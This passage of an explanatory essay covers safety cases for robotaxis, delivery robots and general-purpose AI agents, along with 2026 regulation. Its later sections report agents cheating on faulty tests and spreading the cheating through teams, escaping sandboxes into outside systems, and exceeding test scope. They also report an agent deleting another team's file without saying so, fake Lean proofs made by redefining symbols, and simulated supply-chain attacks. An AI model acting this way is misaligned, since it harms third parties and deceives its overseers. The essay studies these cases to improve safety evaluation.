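Another option is to check again a second later and respond only if both checks raise an alarm. If the errors were independent, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to 10, and the monitor would still detect 98 of the 100 real cases. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a shadow that looks strange now will probably look strange a second later. The delay also means that in a real emergency, the car would travel another 15 metres before responding if it were moving at 15 metres per second.

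Whether 100 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car responds to them. Slowing down a little for a few seconds does almost no harm. Stopping is worthwhile if each stop for a real alarm prevents more than about 100 times the harm that an unnecessary stop causes, which may well be true on an empty side street but could easily be false in the middle lane of a freeway.

### Deciding what to do after an alarm

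Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a problem without being able to choose the right response. If it detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, the vehicle could brake earlier, restrict itself to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. The best choice depends on how weak the brakes are, whether they are likely to get worse and where the vehicle is. Engineers therefore have to verify the choice of fallback as well as the monitor.

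Stopping can be unsafe, as it was when robotaxis got in the way of San Francisco's emergency services. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to things like flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA described this as a functional insufficiency, not a rare edge case.

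False alarms make this worse. If one unnecessary stop in 1,000 blocks an emergency vehicle, the 10,000 false alarms in the calculation above would cause ten such blockages. The fallback would therefore need to be far more reliable than one used only in real emergencies.

Other machines have different safe responses. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels towards the sun, point its antenna at the Earth and wait for instructions. An underwater vehicle that sinks too deep can rise. But according to SACE, a drone blown out to sea by storms has to recognise that landing, its usual response, may no longer be appropriate. Road vehicles are particularly difficult because they have to protect their passengers and everyone around them.

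Engineers can prepare a response for each problem they expect. For example, a car with a dirty camera might slow down and leave the road at the next safe place, while a car with weak brakes might increase its following distance at once. For a problem nobody expected, the car has only a default response, such as pulling over. Engineers can improve this default by having the car consider the surrounding traffic, and they can test it in many situations.

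### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to use delivery robots on a university campus. Each robot weighs 30 kilograms and travels at up to 6 km/h, about the speed of a brisk walk. The company's main claim is that the robots are acceptably safe for people on the campus paths in daylight, when there is no snow or ice.

The company has to argue that the robots rarely hit anyone, cause little damage if they do, and stay within the conditions in which both are true. It also has to argue that it hasn't missed any important hazards. A simplified version of the case might look like this, with invented evidence.

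| Claim | Evidence | Known doubt | Response to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches a person | 2,000 tests with dummies of adults, children and wheelchair users | No test included someone lying on the ground | Run those tests before deployment |
| A collision is unlikely to cause serious injury | Crash tests at 6 km/h | A frail person could fall | Limit the speed to 3 km/h near the health centre |
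| The robot doesn't operate on ice | Tests of its temperature sensor | Shaded paths may freeze first | Stop work below 4°C |
| The list of hazards is good enough | Two separate hazard analyses and 6,000 supervised hours | The trial missed graduation week, when the paths are crowded | Send staff out with the robots that week |

If the 6,000 hours passed without an injury, the zero-failure bound rules out a rate of one or more injuries per 2,000 hours at 95% confidence. That isn't very reassuring, because ten robots working eight hours a day would reach 2,000 hours in 25 days. The case therefore relies heavily on the robots' low weight and speed, which limit the harm from many hazards, including some the company never thought of.

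That is a good way to deal with an incomplete list, but a slow robot could still block a wheelchair ramp or push someone into the path of a bicycle. A robotaxi can't use this approach, because it may weigh two tonnes and has to keep up with traffic. Its operator can't rely on hazards being mild, so it needs much stronger evidence about how often they occur.

### How SACE and UL 4600 deal with unknown hazards

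In a safety case that follows SACE, engineers argue separately that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe if it leaves that context. They therefore can't ignore what happens outside the ODD. If a flash flood catches a car whose ODD excludes floods, the safety case still has to cover what the car does next.

The guidance also marks where a safety case needs a further argument about confidence, including for the list of hazardous scenarios. Engineers produce this list by describing how the system interacts with its surroundings, analysing its decisions, working out which situations could be hazardous and checking the results. They then have to justify the claim that the list is sufficient. For example, they could use a Good-Turing estimate to show how often new types of hazard were still turning up at the end of testing.

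The guidance accepts that analysis of operation outside the ODD won't be exhaustive, because engineers can analyse only the conditions they can imagine. They have to define a strategy that minimises risk there and show that the system follows it. This makes the gap in their knowledge easier to see but doesn't measure it. The guidance also covers only work done before deployment, so a company needs another process for learning from operation.

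UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, provides part of that process. Developers attach *safety performance indicators* to claims in their safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the threshold is crossed, the claim is false. Some indicators record harm that has already happened, such as accidents, while others, such as how often the system is unsure of what it sees, give early warning (Herd and Heinemann, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*).

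An indicator can reveal a hazard that nobody listed. The campus company might claim that its robots come within 20 centimetres of a moving person less than once per 100 hours. If they start doing so every few hours, the claim is false, whatever the cause. Engineers might then discover that students have started riding electric scooters on the paths. This works only if the hazard affects something the company measures. A robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp might never come close to anyone, so this indicator would not detect the problem.

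### Updating confidence from field data

A company can use these indicators to update its safety case as well as to trigger an investigation. Herd and Heinemann do this with *subjective logic*, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the three are

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

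They add up to 1. *W* is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false, and a higher value means it takes more evidence to reduce the uncertainty.

Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. That gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of less than 0.1%. The method then increases the uncertainty, because the test images may not represent real roads well.

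A simulated car next drives past roadworks while a monitor checks each video frame. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses too large a share of the nearby cones. Simply adding these results to the 2,440 earlier test results would make the safety case respond too slowly. If 20 of the next 100 frames were violations, belief would fall only from 95.6% to 95.0%, even though something may have gone badly wrong.

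Frames without violations therefore increase confidence gradually, while a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that this departs from standard Bayesian updating, but chose it so that the safety case reacts quickly to danger.

This seems reasonable for an alarm, but the resulting number is no longer simply the probability that the claim is true. The method also assumes that each batch of frames is independent of the others, which is doubtful if the car spends ten minutes in the same roadworks. A more basic problem is that a car on a real road usually has no way to know that it missed a cone, whereas the simulator records where every cone is. To find missed cones on the road, the company would need people to check samples of the video, or another sensor to compare with the camera.

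Steadily rising confidence can also be misleading, because a cone detector might succeed for months without meeting the arrangement of cones that defeats it.

Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system assess its own verification. A home robot might detect that its earlier tests covered only uncarpeted rooms and warn its owner that it is less reliable on carpet. Under a proposal for "dynamic assurance cases", the information supporting the safety case can change after deployment. More ambitiously, the system could run new tests or simulations and recertify itself. Engineers would then have to verify the part that does the certifying. If that part learns from the same experience as the rest of the robot, it may well misjudge the robot's abilities in the same way.

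### What regulators accept in late 2026

The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 rely heavily on safety cases. A manufacturer has to argue that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, run an audited system for managing safety, show that its test methods are credible, and monitor its vehicles in service. The draft that Sidley Austin examined included general requirements, such as driving without causing a collision, and left manufacturers to justify how they would meet them. It had no numerical performance thresholds.

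The rules come as two texts under different international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the British government expected the UN regulation to take effect in early 2027, which fits the six-month objection period.

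The United States voted for the rules but isn't bound to adopt them into law. European authorities test and approve vehicles before companies can sell them, whereas American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. This *self-certification* is a legal declaration by a company, unlike the technical proposal for a machine to check its own evidence. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and windscreen wipers, but none specifies how well an automated system must drive.

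NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on such a standard. By law, the standard's requirements must be objective, which may make it difficult to use an open-ended safety case as the test. NHTSA has also proposed removing requirements that make little sense without a driver, such as a display showing which gear the car is in. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* reports that the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. The agency is still considering a chapter on safety cases for its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

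Companies whose vehicles don't meet existing standards can apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new process in which the agency sets operating limits for exempted vehicles and can change them later, making the ODD legally binding. A company might begin with a few slow vehicles in one neighbourhood and get permission to expand as the technology improves and evidence accumulates. Zoox, a robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

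Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met every applicable standard, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened an audit the same day, partly to examine how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards didn't apply. The audit isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but it illustrates how self-certification works, since the regulator began to examine Tesla's reasoning only once the cars were in service.

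Britain plans to assess automated vehicles before they are deployed. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In June 2026 the government published a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), with ten draft safety principles for making that judgement. One is that vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits of their design, recognise those limits and have a strategy for when they might exceed them.

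The proposed British standard would require automated vehicles to drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver. This is a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The government considered a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but left it out of the draft because early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met it, and the results would arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise the vehicle. The draft relies instead on observable behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and interacting safely with emergency services. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full scheme.

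### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to deploy the system, and may have spent years and a lot of money on it. Its engineers can collect evidence that supports the conclusion, describe failed tests as unrepresentative and stop looking once the document seems convincing. A clear structure doesn't prevent this, and can even make a weak argument look more thorough than it is.

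This has happened with a conventional aircraft. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers in its design. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm this.

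The usual reply is that someone independent should review the case. The draft UN rules included periodic internal and external audits, and regulators could ask for demonstrations or more tests. Reviewers can also look for *defeaters*, specific reasons a claim or a piece of evidence might be wrong. For the campus robots, a reviewer might ask whether the dummies moved like real children, or how the robots would respond to a white cane.

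Independence alone isn't enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave found had also failed to do its job properly. A reviewer who depends on the company for future work may be reluctant to object, and one who sees only the finished document won't know which tests the company left out. Reviewers need access to the failures and the original data, and someone must be able to delay deployment if their objections are serious. Reviewers should also have different expertise from the designers, since people with the same background tend to miss the same hazards.

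Companies can make the review more informative by stating in advance which results would count against them. The campus company could agree before its trial that it won't deploy the robots if they touch more than two people in 6,000 hours. If they touched five, the company could still argue that three of the contacts didn't matter, but the reviewer would know that it had changed the standard after seeing the results.

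## General-purpose AI agents, whose operating conditions cannot be listed

A company that runs delivery robots on a campus can state where they go, what they do and how hard they could hit someone. A software agent built on a large AI model is much harder to describe this way. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email, receives the result and chooses the next action. An agent may work for hours with nobody checking each step, and a company may sell the same agent to a bank, a hospital and a teenager who wants to build a game.

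The assumptions that hazards are finite, identifiable beforehand and stable were already doubtful for robotaxis. But a robotaxi has only a few commands, such as steering and braking. An agent may also have only a few tools, but if one writes files and another runs them, the agent can do almost anything a program can do.

### A robotaxi and a software agent

| | Robotaxi | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
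| **Operational design domain (ODD)** | Certain streets, speeds and weather | Often whatever the user connects it to |
| **Tasks** | Taking passengers from one place to another | Almost anything a user can type |
| **Measure of harm** | Crashes, injuries and deaths per million miles | No standard measure; harms include lost files, leaked data and wasted money |
| **Human benchmark** | Police and insurance records | Few records of how often people make similar mistakes at work |
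| **Safe way to stop** | Pulling over, which sometimes blocks other people | Taking no further action, which may leave a job half done |

An operator can give an agent something like an operational design domain (ODD) by letting it edit only one folder and cutting off its internet access. These limits are sensible for many jobs, but they remove much of what makes the agent useful.

Rates of harm are difficult to measure for agents because their use has no standard unit, as driving has miles. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as causing no real damage and 121, or 3.4%, as irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks they came from. The 121 severe incidents would be about one in 83,000 tasks if agents had carried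 out 10 million, but one in 83 million if they had carried out 10 billion. Even an accurate rate would combine tasks as different as spelling corrections and bank transfers, so it would be a poor estimate of the risk of either.

Stopping is sometimes easier for an agent than for a car, since a stopped program can't block an ambulance. But an agent that stops while moving customer records between two databases may leave both incomplete. Backups help with that, but not with emails the agent has already sent.

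### Copies, sandboxes and reruns

Agents are much easier to test than cars in one respect, because engineers can copy them and run the same test repeatedly. Engineers can't recreate real road conditions this way, such as the flood a Waymo car encountered in San Antonio.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity test 43 times on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The test asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would have had a 79% chance of missing this behaviour. From the 43 runs, we can estimate that it would happen in roughly 11% to 35% of runs of that test.

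Agents also leave records that other software can search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for failures of the company's *sandboxes*, environments meant to keep an agent away from real systems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely. In four incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident.

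A sandbox is a closed environment only if someone has set it up correctly, which is harder to check than a physical fence. Even a secure sandbox may give misleading results if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own analysis. Running one test 43 times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies in that test, but not what it would do in a different situation.

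### Cheating in company

Many agents now work in teams and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether this makes them more likely to cheat. Vaid wrote down the design and planned analysis of each experiment before running it.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

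When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file showing the code each teammate submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Teammates caused only part of the increase. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, which was enough to make many agents cheat on their own. Later experiments separated the two effects.

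| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task only | 7% |
| The sentence about acceptance, but no teammate's work | 44% |
| The sentence and one accepted cheat | 96% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A new problem with an empty file, after an accepted cheat on the previous problem | 70% |
| A new problem with an empty file, after an empty file on the previous problem | 32% |

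A tester who studied only single agents with the original instructions would have missed both effects. The sentence about acceptance is especially troubling for anyone listing hazards, because it was a true and ordinary description of how the system worked.

A simple calculation shows how misleading tests of single agents could be. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round and the system accepts every cheat. If the agents behave independently, each has a 66% chance of seeing at least one accepted cheat among its 15 teammates. If we apply Vaid's figures of 94% to agents that see an accepted cheat and 4% to the rest, we would expect about ten of the 16 to cheat in the next round, compared with about one based on tests of single agents.

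Other results suggest that the effect varies a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even if those runs were independent, the zero-failure bound rules out only cheating rates above about 3.5%. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

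Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94% isn't an estimate for agents in general. Planting cheats does help separate cause from coincidence. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from each other. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of this effect is unclear, because agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

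### Two models from the same company

Test results can also differ greatly between models from one developer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

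In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A test that measured only free space would have counted the run as a success.

Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation than Gemini 4 Neon, so some of the gap may be due to progress. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. The tests repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, so small differences between these figures may mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by the small number of repetitions.

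A good result for one hazard may not carry over to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but none were among the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, which all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A business that replaces the model in its agent therefore needs new evidence for each hazard, just as a robotaxi company does after a major software release.

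### Safe because it isn't capable enough

Anthropic argues in its risk report that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The latter is much like the campus company's claim that its list of hazards is good enough.

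Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

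The safety case for the campus robots was similarly based on their low weight and speed. But delivery robots don't get heavier with each release, whereas AI companies are trying to make every model more capable than the last. A safety argument based on limited capability therefore has to be made again for each new model, and it will eventually stop working.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access to non-public data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of AI automating AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

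### Safety cases for AI systems

A conventional safety case divides a system into parts, and engineers show that each part meets its specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult for large AI models. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. Many of its tasks have no agreed right answer. A business that builds an agent on another company's model may not control when the model changes.

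Lee and colleagues therefore propose templates that combine several kinds of claim, argument and evidence. Some claims are about capability, for instance that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The evidence is that skilled people tried to get the model to do it and failed, which is convincing only if they tried hard enough.

Lee and colleagues apply their approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate bids for contracts. Nobody certified the officials who used to do this work, so there may be no established standard for the AI to meet. The safety case can instead be an argument that the new process is no worse than the old one. If two officials disagree about 10% of bids, and an official and the AI disagree about 8%, that is some evidence that the AI makes reasonable judgements. But the AI and the officials could still favour the same kind of unsuitable bidder.

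The templates also connect claims to live measurements, so that a model update or a bad result prompts a new review. This is useful, but someone still has to state the claim correctly. "The agent cheats in fewer than 10% of runs" would have been true of Vaid's single agents but badly wrong for the teams. A better claim would specify the instructions, the shared file and how the system accepts work. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that good results for a model in a vehicle or robot don't show that the whole system behaves correctly.

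### Checking a proof before each action

Engineers may not need to predict what an agent will try to do if they can check each action before it takes effect. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) proposes doing this with formal proofs. Each part of the system, such as an agent or a database, has conditions it must always satisfy and rules for how it may change. When an agent proposes an action, every part involved must confirm that the action follows that part's rules. A supervising part must then confirm that any conditions that apply to the parts jointly are met before the action can go ahead.

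Gopinath proved that if each part keeps to its own rules and the supervising parts check the right conditions, the whole system stays within its overall specification. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result. In the shared-storage example, the rule might be that nobody can delete a file without proof that no other team is using it. Like the fence around the robot arm, this one condition replaces a long list of possible mistakes. The agent that deleted the 9,100-megabyte file couldn't have produced that proof, so the file would have survived, whatever the agent's reasons for deleting it.

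Like a parked car, an agent that does nothing would satisfy almost any list of prohibitions. Gopinath therefore sets two limits on its behaviour:

*L*min ⊆ *L*system ⊆ *L*max

*L*system is the set of everything the system can do, *L*max is the set of everything it may do, and *L*min is the set of everything it must be able to do. The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second. The right-hand part rules out forbidden behaviour, and the left-hand part rules out a system that is safe only because it is useless. Further proof is needed to show that the system will finish a task in good time.

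Gopinath acknowledges that a proof covers only the properties that people and institutions choose to specify, and that the network of proof checkers is still a proposal. Someone would also have to prove that the real software and its effects on the outside world match the mathematical model. That may be feasible for payments, permissions and deletions, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that an email is tactful or a market report is fair.

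Agents may also find gaps between a formal statement and what people meant by it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean. One discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in it. The text of the conjecture hadn't changed, so the checker accepted the proof. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Similarly, a rule against deleting files that are in use would offer little protection if the agent could edit the record of which files are in use.

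### Can broad competence replace the list?

Arguably, general-purpose agents need a list of hazards less than robotaxis do. Large AI models have learned from a very wide range of human writing, so they may be able to respond sensibly to situations their developers never considered, much as the crew of the 747 that flew into volcanic ash knew enough about flying to improvise. For example, a general-purpose model has learned what a burst water main is, whereas a robotaxi may have no rule for one.

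This is a serious argument, and an agent need not fail whenever it meets something new. But the same competence can help it find loopholes. Redefining the symbols in a theorem was a clever response to an unforeseen situation, but nobody wanted that response. The 747's crew were competent, but they also wanted to land safely.

More capable models aren't reliably better behaved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the OpenAI model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempted, not what it could have done in normal use. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in only 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs, but that test measured something different, so it doesn't show whether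 OpenAI fixed the earlier problem.

Better evidence would come from situations that the developers had no chance to prepare for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) offers one way to collect it. The benchmark hides detectable loopholes in ordinary computer tasks and tests whether instructions can stop agents from exploiting loopholes that the instructions don't mention. If broad competence replaces a list of operating conditions, an agent should do nearly as well in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. Failure rates of 2% in familiar situations and 3% in unfamiliar ones would support the argument, while 2% and 30% would count heavily against it.

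The tests should also include teammates, misleading records and real opportunities to cause harm inside a secure sandbox. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence would require an agent to handle about 300 independently chosen situations without a failure. Running one situation 300 times wouldn't be enough. This is far less testing than driving 275 million miles, but someone has to come up with 300 situations typical of the surprises agents will meet at work.
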